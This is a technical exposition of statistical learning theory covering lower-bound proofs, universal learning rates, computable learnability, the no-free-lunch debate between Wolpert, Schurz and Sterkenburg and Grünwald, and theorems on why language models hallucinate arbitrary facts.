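The opponent in this proof draws the thresholds at random, in the same way for every m, and the error averaged over the draw is at least about k/(2m). This average alone does not show that any single set of thresholds gives a high error at infinitely many sample sizes. In a table with a row for each set of thresholds and a column for each sample size, every column can have a high average while the high entries fall in different rows each time. Antos and Lugosi rule this out by bounding a part of the error that never exceeds about four times its average in any column. In each column, at least a fixed share of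 the rows must then have high entries, so some row has high entries in infinitely many columns.

They also show how the step fails without such a limit. In their example, each function labels one whole number 1 and all others 0, and both the examples and that number are drawn from a suitable slowly decaying distribution. Averaged over this draw, every learner's error falls no faster than a fixed power of m. Yet for each fixed function, a learner that answers 0 until it sees the label 1 has an error that falls exponentially. The average at each m comes mainly from numbers so rare that the sample has probably missed them, and these numbers change as m grows.

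Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth state in a 1994 corollary that one problem forces many mistakes in total at every sample size. But Antos and Lugosi found that the proof gives a different problem for each size.

### The possible rates on fixed problems

*A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) determines how fast the average error can fall when the constants may depend on the problem. For every class with at least three functions, in the realizable setting, the best rate is exponential, 1/m, or arbitrarily slow. In the arbitrarily slow case, there is still a learner whose error tends to zero on every problem. But for every learner and every sequence that tends to zero, there is a problem on which the error exceeds a fixed multiple of that sequence for infinitely many m.

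The rate depends on infinite versions of the Littlestone tree from the previous section. If the class shatters no infinite Littlestone tree, the rate is exponential. Thresholds on the whole numbers allow a binary search of any finite length, but one of the two answers to the first question leaves only finitely many thresholds, so no infinite tree exists. Thresholds on the real line allow an infinite search, and the rate is 1/m. The rate becomes arbitrarily slow when an adversary can present one point, then two, then three, without end, and every labeling of each new group is still possible.

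The VC dimension alone does not determine the rate. If a domain is split into blocks of 1, 2, 3, … points, the class of functions that label one block arbitrarily and everything else 0 has infinite VC dimension. But a single example labelled 1 identifies the block and leaves only finitely many functions.

| Class | VC dimension | Best rate on fixed problems |
|---|---|---|
| All labellings of 11 points | 11 | exponential |
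| Thresholds on the whole numbers | 1 | exponential |
| Thresholds on the real line | 1 | 1/m |
| Any pattern within one block | infinite | exponential |
| The block class together with thresholds on a separate real line | infinite | 1/m |
| All labellings of the whole numbers | infinite | arbitrarily slow |

An exponential rate guarantees little about the error at any particular sample size. With equal weights on two million shattered points, a learner that memorizes its examples and guesses at random on unseen points has an average error of about (1/2)e^(−m/2,000,000) after m examples. This falls exponentially, but it is still about 30% after a million examples.

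*Fine-Grained Distribution-Dependent Learning Curves* (Bousquet, Moran and colleagues, 2022) identifies the number that replaces the VC dimension in a strong lower bound, a question Antos and Lugosi left open. It is the largest d for which an adversary can present d points at a time forever, with all 2^d label patterns possible each time. If d is finite, some learner has an average error of at most order d/m plus a term that falls exponentially at a rate that depends on the problem. For every learner, there is a problem on which the error is of order d/m for infinitely many m. For the class of all labellings of 11 points, d is 0, so only the exponential term remains.

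The choice of learner matters more here than in the PAC setting, where any consistent learner that returns a member of the class comes within a logarithmic factor of the best. For some classes with an exponential rate, certain consistent learners are arbitrarily slow. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Hanneke and Xu, 2024) shows that consistent learners that return a member of the class have four possible rates, and the additional one is log(m)/m.

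Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, drop the assumption that some function in the class labels the data correctly. The rate for finite classes is still exponential. For infinite classes, the same trees distinguish three cases: a rate just short of exponential, a rate somewhat faster than 1/√m, and arbitrarily slow convergence.

### What the learner can know about the distribution

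All the problems in the basic family have the same marginal D. Unlabelled examples could reveal at most D, so they contain no information about the labels.

A proof can go wrong if the marginal changes with the label pattern. Suppose that an opponent chooses any nonempty subset of four points to label 1 and spreads D evenly over that subset. Every example and every test point then has the label 1, so a learner that always answers 1 makes no mistakes, even though any of the 15 subsets is possible. The pairing argument fails because two patterns that differ at v no longer give v the same probability.

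An opponent may vary the marginal, but the result is then weaker. Bousquet and colleagues (2020) chose the labels and the marginal together, which left open whether unlabelled data could help a learner beat the 1/m bound. The 2022 paper rules this out for classes with a finite value of the new dimension. Its hard marginal depends only on the class, so the bound holds even for a learner that knows this marginal.

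The same class may be easy to learn under another marginal. If the numbers have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, those after the seventh have a total probability below 0.8%. For ε = 0.01, a learner that knows D can therefore ignore them and treat the class of all labellings as a class of 128 functions. *Distribution-Dependent Sample Complexity of Large Margin Learning* (2012) points out more generally that a lower bound for one distribution indicates little about others that satisfy the same assumptions.

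We can also use unlabelled data to estimate how well a learner is doing. If 2% of a large fresh batch of unlabelled points are missing from the labelled sample, the unseen mass is about 2%, so with clean labels a memorizer's error is at most about 2%. This estimate works for any D, whereas no guarantee made before seeing data could hold for every D.

### Missing patterns and extra information

The pairing argument needs both patterns of every pair to be in the class. Suppose somebody labels each of ten points on a line by a coin toss and tries to prove from this that intervals are hard to learn. Intervals produce only 56 of the 1,024 possible patterns. If the third and seventh points have the label 1, so do the three points between them, and the learner can predict these labels without seeing them. A correct proof can use at most two of the ten points, because intervals have VC dimension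 2.

When the VC dimension is infinite, the basic proof needs a shattered set of every finite size, and these sets may be unrelated to one another. The older proof that rates can be arbitrarily slow, which Bousquet and colleagues attribute to Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, needs one infinite set whose finite subsets are all shattered. The block class has shattered sets of every finite size but no such infinite set, so the older proof does not apply to it, and the class's rate is exponential.

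The learner must also receive no information about the labels except the sample. Suppose it has seen the labels of two of four points and somebody tells it whether the total number of 1s is even. Each unseen label is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the average error does not change. But only two patterns remain possible instead of four, so the learner's chance of getting both labels right rises from 1/4 to 1/2. A hint can therefore invalidate a bound on the probability of failure even when a bound on the average error still holds.

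A learner also has an advantage if it can choose which examples to have labelled. Bousquet and colleagues report Hanneke's 2012 result that, for any class of finite VC dimension, there is such a learner whose error falls faster than 1/m on every fixed problem, where m is the number of labels it requests. The strong bound of Antos and Lugosi therefore does not apply to this learner.

### When the learner must be a computer program

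The basic proof does not need uncomputable or non-measurable labelling functions, because a program can store any pattern of labels on finitely many points as a list, and every function on a finite set is measurable. The proof therefore still holds if such functions are banned, as long as the remaining functions shatter the set. Measurability is a bigger problem when proving that a learner succeeds. Bousquet and colleagues build their learners from winning strategies in infinite games, and they have to prove that measurable strategies exist, because otherwise the learners could fail on random data.

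If learners must be computer programs, finite VC dimension is no longer enough for learning. Sterkenburg (2022), in *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners*, shows this in the setting Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2020, where both the learner and the functions it returns must be computable, with no limit on running time.

The lower-bound proof does not identify the bad labelling, but if the learner is a program, another program can find it. In the four-point example, this second program runs the learner on every combination of the 16 labellings and 16 sample vectors, fills in the 256 entries of the table, and returns the labelling whose row has the highest average error. The same procedure works for any m and any 2m points.

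Suppose the learner succeeds on H with m examples, for ε = 1/8 and some δ below 1/7. The labelling the program finds cannot come from H, because the learner fails on it. So a computable learner for H provides an algorithm that takes any 2m points and outputs a labelling of them that H does not produce.

Finite VC dimension guarantees that every large enough set has a missing pattern, but there may be no algorithm that finds one. Sterkenburg uses this to construct a class of VC dimension 1 that no computable learner can learn, even if it may return functions outside the class. In *Find a witness or shatter*, Delle Rose, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2023) define the effective VC dimension of a class as the smallest k for which an algorithm can name a missing pattern on any k + 1 points. They prove that some computable learner succeeds on the class if and only if this number is finite.

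Requiring the learner to be proper can make a class unlearnable by any algorithm. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, the i-th function labels the number 2i with 1. It also labels 2i + 1 with 1 if the i-th computer program eventually stops when given its own number as input, and it labels everything else 0. If every example is the number 2i with label 1, a proper learner has to return the i-th function, since no other function in the class fits. We could then evaluate that function at 2i + 1 to find out whether the program stops, but no algorithm can decide this for all programs. An improper learner can avoid this problem by answering 1 only at numbers it has seen with that label, because each function labels at most two numbers with 1.

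Delle Rose and colleagues also construct a class that has a proper computable learner, but no computable function bounds the number of examples such a learner needs. *On the Computability of Multiclass PAC Learning* (2025) extends the search for a bad labelling to more than two labels, using the Natarajan dimension. *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning* (Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner, 2024) considers learners that must also withstand small changes to the test points. Some classes have a computable learner and a robust learner, but no learner that is both.

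Most of these classes were designed as counterexamples. *Computable learning of natural hypothesis classes* (2024) makes precise the question of whether a natural class can have finite VC dimension but no computable learner.

### From a huge VC dimension to "cannot learn in practice"

When a learner's class has infinite VC dimension, or a VC dimension far above the number of examples, the theorem shows only that the learner fails on some distribution and labelling at that sample size. People sometimes conclude that the learner cannot succeed in practice, but that follows only if the actual problem is about as hard for this learner as the worst case.

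The premise is false for the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, because hardly any probability remains unseen. It can also be false when most of the points are unseen. Suppose D is uniform on the numbers from 1 to 2,000 and the learner gets 1,000 examples, which leave about 61% of the numbers unseen. The learner gives each number the label of the nearest number in its sample. If the true labels follow a threshold somewhere in the middle, it mislabels only about one of the 2,000 numbers on average. For some other labelling, its average error is at least 30%.

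The lower bound depends on the class from which the true function may come, not the class of functions the learner can output. In this example, the true function comes from the class of thresholds, which has VC dimension 1. With 1,000 examples, the nearest-number rule can fit any labels on any 1,000 of the numbers, so the class of its possible outputs has VC dimension 1,000. A learner's ability to fit any labels in its sample does not prove that it will predict badly. If coin tosses had fixed the 2,000 labels instead, restricting the learner to a simpler class of outputs would not bring its expected error below 30%.

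Whether the premise holds depends on the data. Bousquet and colleagues note that real data are rarely worst-case, and cite experiments by Cohn and Tesauro in the early 1990s in which errors fell much faster than the PAC bounds suggest. Their explanation is that a practitioner usually works with one fixed source of data, while the PAC bound describes the worst source at each sample size.

In *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026) prove that no sample size works for all distributions when the class of functions is very rich. This lower bound does not rule out a weaker guarantee, in which the sample size may depend on the distribution, and they prove that a learner can then reach nearly the best possible value on each distribution. However, a user who does not know the distribution cannot calculate in advance how many examples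 will be enough.

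## No-free-lunch theorems and the problem of induction

Two different results share the name "no-free-lunch theorem". Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use it in their textbook for the basic averaging proof. The name originally referred to theorems that David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, chiefly in Schaffer's *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* (1994) and Wolpert's *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). Wolpert and Schaffer concluded that all learners are equally good on average. Philosophers have connected this conclusion with David Hume's argument that nothing justifies reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones.

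### Counting the functions that fit the data

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a short form of the counting argument. Suppose there are n points and k possible labels, and a learner has seen the correct labels of m different points. Exactly k^(n−m) functions fit the data, because each unseen point can still have any of the k labels. At any one unseen point, k^(n−m−1) of these functions give each label. Any prediction there is therefore right for 1/k of the functions that fit, or half of them when there are two labels.

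Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give the example of someone who predicts on three mornings whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories. A deterministic learner needs one prediction for each of the seven possible records of earlier mornings, so there are 2⁷ = 128 learners. Each learner makes no mistakes on one history, one mistake on three, two on three, and three on one, because each sequence of right and wrong predictions corresponds to exactly one history for that learner.

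Wolpert and Schaffer extend the count to random samples by measuring the off-training-set error, which is the probability of a wrong prediction on a new point, given that the point is not in the sample. If we weight all labelling functions equally, every learner has an average off-training-set error of 1/2, for every distribution of the points and every sample size that leaves some points unseen. The original theorem also allows noise. Each point then has its own probability of the label 1, and we average over all values of that probability between 0 and 1, weighted equally.

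The learners are no longer equal if we also count the seen points, because a learner that memorizes its sample then beats one that contradicts it. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) defends counting only unseen points because how well a learner reproduces its training set is usually not what we want to measure. Equality also depends on how we score predictions. If the penalty is the squared distance from the true label, a learner that always answers 1/2 loses 1/4 at each unseen point, while one that answers 0 or 1 loses 1/2 on average.

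### From equal averages to a defeat for each learner

Four changes turn this theorem for two labels into the one about shattered sets.

1. Multiply the average off-training-set error of 1/2 by the unseen mass. The result is the average ordinary error of a learner that makes no mistakes on seen points, and a lower bound for every other learner.
2. Choose the distribution. If D is uniform on 2m points, at least half of the probability is unseen, so the average ordinary error is at least 1/4.
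3. Replace the average over labellings by the worst labelling, whose error is at least as high as the average.
4. Keep only the functions that the argument needs. Any class that shatters the 2m points is rich enough.

| | Wolpert and Schaffer | Shattered set |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | All, with equal weight | Any class that shatters enough points |
| Distribution of the points | Any | Chosen by the opponent |
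| Error | On unseen points only | On all points |
| Conclusion | All learners have the same average | Each learner fails on some problem |

The second step matters when most of the probability lies on a few points. With the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on from the previous section, the average off-training-set error after 100 examples is still 1/2, but a learner that memorizes its sample has an average ordinary error of 0.7%.

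After the third step, the conclusion no longer involves the equal weights, but we also can't call all learners equal anymore. We can only conclude that every learner fails on some problem that another learner solves.

### Why guarantees for learners survive

For every distribution, empirical risk minimization over a finite class F with n examples has expected error at most √(ln|F|/(2n)) above that of the best function in F. The opposite rule, which picks the function with the most mistakes on the sample, has expected error at most the same amount below that of the worst function in F. Yet the two rules have the same average off-training-set error.

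Wolpert has suggested that the conflict disappears because the guarantee concerns ordinary error. Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that this cannot be the whole explanation, since the two kinds of error are often almost equal. With 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations equally likely, and a million examples, their expected values differ by less than one millionth.

The class is the better explanation. Suppose F has 1,000 functions. With a million examples, the first rule's error is within 0.0019 of the best function's, and the second rule's is within 0.0019 of the worst function's. But if a fair coin decides the label of each of the 2⁴⁰ points, all 1,000 functions almost certainly have errors within a few millionths of 1/2. The best and worst functions then predict almost equally badly, and both guarantees still hold. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that, where the guarantee is tight and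 the two errors agree, the second rule can beat the first only if F contains nothing much better than guessing.

### The dispute over the uniform average

Hume argued that pure logic cannot show that induction works, because we can suppose without contradiction that unobserved cases will differ from observed ones. Past success cannot show it either, because inferring future success from past success is itself an induction. Schaffer concluded that "methods for induction to unseen cases cannot be justified rigorously". Schurz (2016), in *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-Induction*, calls Wolpert's theorem a radicalized version of Hume's scepticism. Hume left open whether induction works, whereas the theorem implies that, on average, induction does only as well as guessing when all possibilities are weighted equally.

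Critics reply that weighting all labellings equally assumes the conclusion. Equal weights make the labels of different points independent fair coin tosses, so the seen labels carry no information about the unseen ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, who describe the uniform distribution as the definition of a random universe in which nobody can learn. On 1,000 points in a row, a threshold can produce only 1,001 of the 2^1000 labellings, and those 1,001 have a total weight of about 10^(−298). Someone who took these weights as beliefs would be practically certain, before seeing any data, that no threshold had produced the labels.

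Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, answers that the theorems are a tool for comparing learners when we assume nothing, and make no claim about how the world is. Objecting that real problems are not uniformly distributed does not help, because the objection does not establish which non-uniform distribution is right, and different ones favour different learners. Wolpert also averages over all prior distributions on labelling functions and again finds all learners equal. Loosely speaking, learner A beats learner B under as many priors as B beats A.

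This second average gives no independent support. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, points out that a uniform average over priors is itself a uniform prior. With two labellings, for example, a prior gives them the probabilities p and 1 − p. If all values of p count equally, their average is 1/2, so each labelling has the same weight as in the first average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald make the same objection. They also respond to Wolpert's demand that users of a learner show that the true distribution favours it, arguing that Wolpert first has to justify the uniform distribution, or indeed any distribution over learning problems.

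The critics are right that an average over all labellings describes the set of labellings, and that it is an expectation about the next problem only if we have a reason to weight the labellings equally. Wolpert is also right that rejecting equal weights does not by itself give us a reason to prefer any learner.

### Counting failures without weights

Some results about failure use no weights. In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot (2020) studies learners that see an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one bit at a time, and predict the next bit at each step. A learner succeeds on a sequence if all its predictions are correct from some point on.

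Every learner succeeds on only countably many sequences, meaning that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the learner makes no mistakes on a sequence after the first N bits, those N bits determine the rest, because each later bit matches the learner's prediction. There are only countably many finite strings of bits but uncountably many infinite sequences, so the learner fails on uncountably many sequences.

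If we relax the criterion to allow infinitely many mistakes, as long as their share tends to zero, a learner can succeed on uncountably many sequences. Belot proves that these sequences still form a "meagre" set, a topologist's term for a negligible one. We can see why with a game in which two players take turns adding finite strings to a growing sequence. A set is meagre if the second player can always keep the resulting sequence out of it. On each turn, the second player adds bits that contradict the learner's predictions until at least half of all the predictions so far are wrong, which prevents the share of mistakes from tending to zero.

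Two further constructions show why no learner is best:

- An "evil twin" always predicts the opposite bit. No sequence lets both twins succeed.
- For any learner, take the sequence whose every bit contradicts its prediction. A second learner follows this sequence for as long as it fits the data and otherwise copies the first. The second succeeds wherever the first does, and on one sequence more.

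In the second construction, one learner is strictly better than another, although none is best, which conflicts with the slogan that all learners are equal. The phrase "incomparably more failures than successes" compares the sizes of two sets and does not imply any probability of failure. A learner with unlimited computing power can succeed on every sequence that a computer program could generate, by listing all those sequences and predicting from the first one that still fits the data. No program can do the same, because another program can generate the sequence that contradicts its predictions.

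### Learners that take a model as input

If no rule from data to predictions is best, any reason to prefer one rule over another must come from something besides the data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard methods are designed to take this as an input. Empirical risk minimization, for example, takes a sample and a class of functions, and is undefined without the class. They call such a method model-dependent. Once a user fixes the class, the method becomes a data-only rule, and the no-free-lunch theorems apply to it.

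A guarantee for a model-dependent method is relative to the model. Whichever class of functions the user supplies, the method does nearly as well as any function in that class. Cross-validation has a similar guarantee. In its simplest form, it trains several learners on half of the sample and keeps the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the other half. With 1,000 learners and 10,000 examples, the expected error of the chosen rule exceeds that of the best one by at most √(ln 1000/10,000), or about 0.026. Anti-cross-validation keeps the learner that makes the most mistakes. In Wolpert's view, the theorems leave both methods equally justified. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that, relative to any given set of learners, cross-validation is provably close to the best and anti-cross-validation to the worst.

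The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that Hume reversed two quantifiers. Every induction needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that there is one assumption, such as "nature is uniform", that every induction needs. A biologist and an engineer can each defend an assumption about their own subject without first proving that the universe as a whole is regular enough to learn from.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that empirical risk minimization has a bias of its own, since it relies on past errors to predict future ones. But they trace this bias to the assumption that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, which is part of how the problem is stated. They also concede that the choice of model still needs a justification, which will rest on further assumptions. Justifying those assumptions soon leads outside machine learning, to Hume's original problem. In *Statistical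 learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), the methods likewise have a model-relative justification, but no model has an absolute one.

### Doing as well as the best available method

Schurz tries to avoid the choice of model by comparing a learner with its rivals as the data arrive. A meta-inductive learner observes the predictions of the methods it can access and gives more weight to the methods that have predicted well. In the long run it is about as successful as the best of them, on every sequence and without any assumption about the world. Schurz presents this as a justification of induction.

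The oatmeal example shows how such a guarantee can coexist with equal averages. One method always predicts "tasty", another always predicts "not tasty", and a third learner follows whichever has been right more often so far, predicting "tasty" when they are tied. All three average 1.5 mistakes over the eight histories. But each fixed method makes three more mistakes than the other on its worst history, while the third learner never makes more than two more mistakes than the better fixed method.

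Simple imitation is unreliable, however. If the mornings alternate between "not tasty" and "tasty", starting with "not tasty", the third learner is wrong every time because it always switches too late, while "always tasty" is right half the time. Schurz therefore relies on methods that mix the predictions with changing weights.

Wolpert accepts the mathematics and calls it a "head-to-head" comparison of how two learners' errors vary together from problem to problem. The theorems show only that the learners' separate averages are equal. He thinks standard Bayesian decision theory gives no reason to prefer a learner for its head-to-head advantages. He adds that scientists compare few theories and seldom revise them, so guarantees for constant revision have little bearing on actual science.

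Wolpert also gives a counterexample to the claim that meta-induction succeeds whenever some method does. In it, cross-validation chooses between a rule that predicts the majority label in its sample and one that predicts the minority label. Anti-cross-validation makes the opposite choice, so exactly one of the two is right at every unseen point. If every point has the same label, cross-validation is always right. By the no-free-lunch theorem, there must also be priors under which anti-cross-validation beats guessing, and under those priors cross-validation does worse than guessing.

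Schurz agrees, but replies that the guarantee covers only accessible methods. If the meta-inductive learner had access to the predictions of anti-cross-validation, it would come to match their success. Schurz responds to the equal averages by noting that the uniform distribution gives probability zero to the set of infinite sequences on which meta-induction clearly outperforms its rivals. This set is uncountable, and an intelligent method can gain only on the sequences in it. The learner suffers a small loss in the short run, which Schurz considers acceptable as insurance against large losses.

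Wolpert and Schurz therefore disagree about the standard of success. Wolpert compares learners by their average performance, while Schurz considers a learner's largest shortfall against the available rivals. Schurz's standard has the advantage of needing no weights on possible worlds. It is also modest, because a learner can meet it and still predict badly if every method available to it does too.

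### Learning from past learning problems

Ebtekar and colleagues, including Hutter, show why experience cannot be the ultimate justification for the missing assumptions. Experience does seem to support them, since rules that favoured simple patterns usually did well on the many problems we have already solved. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argued in this way in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, saying that the world is clearly full of structure and that the theorems' pessimism contradicts our experience.

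They apply the same count to a series of problems. Suppose that a learner faces N problems in turn and learns the complete labelling function of each one after solving it. With n points and k labels, each problem has k^n possible functions. If we number these functions, the whole series becomes a single function that assigns one of the numbers to each problem. After m problems, any particular function comes next in exactly k^((N−m−1)n) of the series that fit the past. For example, two points and two labels give four possible functions. Even if every earlier function was constant, each of the four comes next in the same number of the series that fit the past.

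The same counting argument applies to evolution. Suppose that each creature computes a fixed function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same set of numbers, and survives a day only if it gives the right answer to that day's input. The right answer is always the input itself, and the first three inputs are 4, 8 and 11. If the initial population contains every such function in equal numbers, selection removes the functions that fail on these inputs, but every answer to a new input remains equally common among the survivors. If the fourth day's input is new, only one in 19 of them answers it correctly.

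A small VC dimension limits the gap between errors on the sample and errors on new points, but it does not determine which small class contains a good function. In the same example, let f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with remainders taken after division by 19. Both fit the three observations, but at 0 they give 0 and 9. f₁ belongs to the class of 361 straight lines, and f₂ belongs to the class of 361 functions formed by adding the fixed cubic to each line. Because the classes are the same size, counting functions gives no reason to prefer the first. Similarly, with two labels, flipping the labels of every function in a class on any chosen set of points does not change the class's VC dimension.

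### The case for short programs

Ebtekar and colleagues propose a bias towards short programs. They start from Solomonoff induction, which mixes the predictions of all possible programs and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ). The mixture therefore gives any sequence at least 2^(−ℓ) times the probability that an ℓ-bit program gives it. If the loss on each bit is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability given to the bit that occurred, the mixture's total loss is at most ℓ bits higher than the program's, plus a constant that depends on the choice of computer. Ignoring that constant, the excess loss relative to a 1,000-bit program is at most 0.001 bits per prediction over a million predictions.

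A program's length depends on the programming language, so by choosing the language we can present almost any preference as a preference for short descriptions. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore measure length from an "information vantage point", which includes all the data, languages and software that the learner can already use. A program then counts as short if it is easy to reach from that vantage point, an idea they take from Schurz's emphasis on accessible methods.

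Their main theorem limits how far a rival can outperform this version of Solomonoff induction. Up to a constant, the rival's advantage in total loss is at most the information its code contains about the data beyond what is available from the vantage point. A program that already contains next year's sports results, for example, can easily predict them better. They also prove that no short procedure, even a randomized one, can be expected to produce such a program.

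Like Schurz's result, this one shows only that no realistic alternative will do much better, not that the predictions will be accurate. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge further limits. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly. The guarantee also fails if the learner must commit to 0 or 1 and is judged by its number of mistakes, as in the shattered-set proofs. There is then a sequence on which it is wrong every time, while either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time. No program can generate that sequence, so they doubt that it would arise naturally.

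Rathmanner and Hutter call Solomonoff induction a "gold standard", and Ebtekar and colleagues name McGregor, Herrmann, Neth and Sterkenburg as critics of that view. Ebtekar and colleagues also distinguish their case from the 2024 argument by Goldblum and colleagues that real data and neural networks both tend toward low complexity. They do not dispute this, but ask in which language the complexity is low. They add that an argument from past success faces the same counting argument, applied to past problems.

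### Networks that can fit random labels

Sterkenburg and Grünwald, like Ebtekar and colleagues, discuss neural networks and cite the 2017 paper *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* by Zhang and colleagues. Large image-recognition networks can fit their training images perfectly even when the labels are random, yet networks of the same design predict well on new images when the labels are real.

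If a network can fit every labelling of its sample, as the nearest-number rule in the previous section could, a guarantee based on the VC dimension cannot explain its success. That success is still consistent with the shattered-set theorem, which implies only that the network fails on some labelling. It fails on random labels almost every time. Good predictions on real images show that the images' labels are not like coin tosses and that the network favours suitable functions among the many that fit, but not that it would succeed on every problem.

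Researchers are still investigating what produces this preference. Ebtekar and colleagues reject the common explanation that networks can approximate any function, because histograms can do that too. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point to the training procedure, which tends to find simple solutions among the many that fit the data, so the bias does not come from the class of functions alone. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that in wide networks, a disproportionately large share of parameter settings compute functions that much narrower networks could also compute. A narrow network resembles a short program in some ways, but nobody has yet shown that the preference extends to short programs in general.

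## A worked case: language models and arbitrary facts

A language model assigns a probability to every possible text and writes by sampling according to those probabilities. Researchers call its plausible but false statements hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that models of a certain kind must hallucinate at a certain rate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the proof to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". Their proof is a form of the averaging argument, so we can check it the same way as the others.

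### Birthdays as unseen points

In the arbitrary-facts model, the correct answer to each question is drawn uniformly at random from a finite set of possible answers, independently of the other questions. The training text consists of N pairs of a question and a response, drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The text contains no errors, because the response to each question is the correct answer with some fixed probability and otherwise "I don't know". If the questions ask for people's birthdays, each has 365 possible answers, 364 of them wrong.

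The points are questions about people's birthdays, and the labels are the correct answers. Knowing one person's birthday reveals nothing about another's, so any date given for a person missing from the training text is right with probability 1/365. Answering "I don't know" does not count as an error, but giving a wrong date does.

The theorem here keeps random labelling as an assumption about the world, whereas the basic proof used it only as a step towards a conclusion that doesn't assume it. The theorem holds for most random draws of the facts, so it applies to real facts only if they have as little pattern as random ones.

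### Estimating the unseen mass from facts seen once

The unseen mass can't be observed directly, but it can be estimated from the training text. The Good–Turing estimate, an idea of Alan Turing's that I. J. Good published in 1953, is the share of draws whose point occurs exactly once in the sample.

The estimate works because the point from a randomly chosen draw occurs only once if none of the other N − 1 draws produced it. The expected share of such singletons after N draws is therefore exactly the expected unseen mass after N − 1 draws, whatever the distribution. One more draw lowers the expected unseen mass by at most 1/N. By the inequality that Kalai and colleagues quote, a single sample of a million draws gives an estimate within 0.6 percentage points of the true unseen mass with probability 99%.

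Suppose that half of all statements about birthdays concern ten famous people, and the other half are spread evenly over 5,000 obscure ones. The training text has 10,000 statements, all of which give the date. Each obscure person is missing from the text with probability (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 36.8%, so the unseen mass is half of that, 18.4%. About 1,840 of the 10,000 statements concern somebody mentioned only once, which is also 18.4%.

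The estimate's denominator is the number of statements. Of the roughly 3,170 different people mentioned in the text, 58% appear once, but this larger figure does not estimate the unseen mass. The estimate also does not imply errors about the people mentioned once, because a model that memorizes its training text can reproduce their birthdays. Its errors concern people who do not appear in the text.

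### The theorem and its error terms

Let s be the share of training pairs whose question is answered exactly once in the text, and let W be the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. Kalai and colleagues prove that for every learning method, with probability at least 99% over the facts and the training text, the model's error is at least

> s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model produces any of the responses to which it gives a probability above 1/W and how often those responses occur in the distribution of the training text.

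The proof turns the model into a classifier that tries to tell true answers from false ones.

1. The classifier accepts a response if the model gives it a probability above 1/W. Half of its test cases are responses drawn as in the training text, and half are wrong answers picked at random.
2. For an unseen question, we can imagine drawing the correct answer after training has finished. If the classifier accepts a share q of the possible answers, it rejects the correct one with probability 1 − q and accepts a random wrong one with probability q. It is therefore wrong half the time, whatever q is.
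3. A wrong answer that the classifier accepts has a probability above 1/W, so the model often produces it.
4. If the classifier rejects correct answers, part of the training distribution lies among the rejected responses. A model with δ = 0 must put the same total probability there. At most two rejected responses to each question are valid (the correct answer and "I don't know"), and each has probability at most 1/W. The rest of that probability falls on wrong answers.

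Steps 3 and 4 show that the model's error is at least twice the classifier's error, minus 2/W and δ. By step 2, twice the classifier's error is at least roughly the unseen mass, which s estimates. The term with √N accounts for the random variation.

For the 10,000 statements in the example, that term alone is 0.90, so the theorem gives no information. If we multiply the numbers of statements and obscure people by 100, s stays at 18.4% and the bound becomes 6.1%. With 100 million statements and 50 million obscure people, the bound is 16.4%. The paper's illustration of the theorem, that models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts if 20% of them appear once, leaves out all three correction terms.

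For large N, the bound is nearly the best possible. A simple learner memorizes the answers it has seen and outputs "I don't know" as often as that response appears in the training text. When it does answer an unseen question, it picks an answer at random. This learner has δ = 0, and its error is at most s + 13/√N with 99% probability. In the example, it is wrong about 18.3% of the time.

### Infinitely many errors with a small total probability

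Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove two negative results that do not involve calibration. The first generalizes the no-free-lunch theorem to p possible answers. If there are at least twice as many questions as training examples, every learner has an average error of at least (1 − 1/p)/2 on some problem. This bound is slightly weaker than the k-label bound given earlier. For infinitely many answers, they replace the bound with its limit, 1/2, and conclude that the error is at least 1/4 with probability at least 1/3.

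Their proof of the infinite case has a gap. For every small η it gives a problem on which the average error is at least 1/2 − η, but the problem may change with η, so there may be no single problem on which the average error reaches 1/2. Accounting for repeated draws closes the gap for learners with at least two examples. The average unseen mass is then at least 9/16, so with nine possible answers the average error is at least (8/9) × (9/16) = 1/2.

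The second negative result adapts earlier work by Xu and colleagues and does not involve learning. All computer programs that turn a question into an answer can be numbered, and so can all questions. The correct answer to question i is defined as the first string that none of the first i programs gives for it. Program 7 is then wrong on question 7 and on every later question. So there is a single set of correct answers on which every program, however it was trained, makes infinitely many errors.

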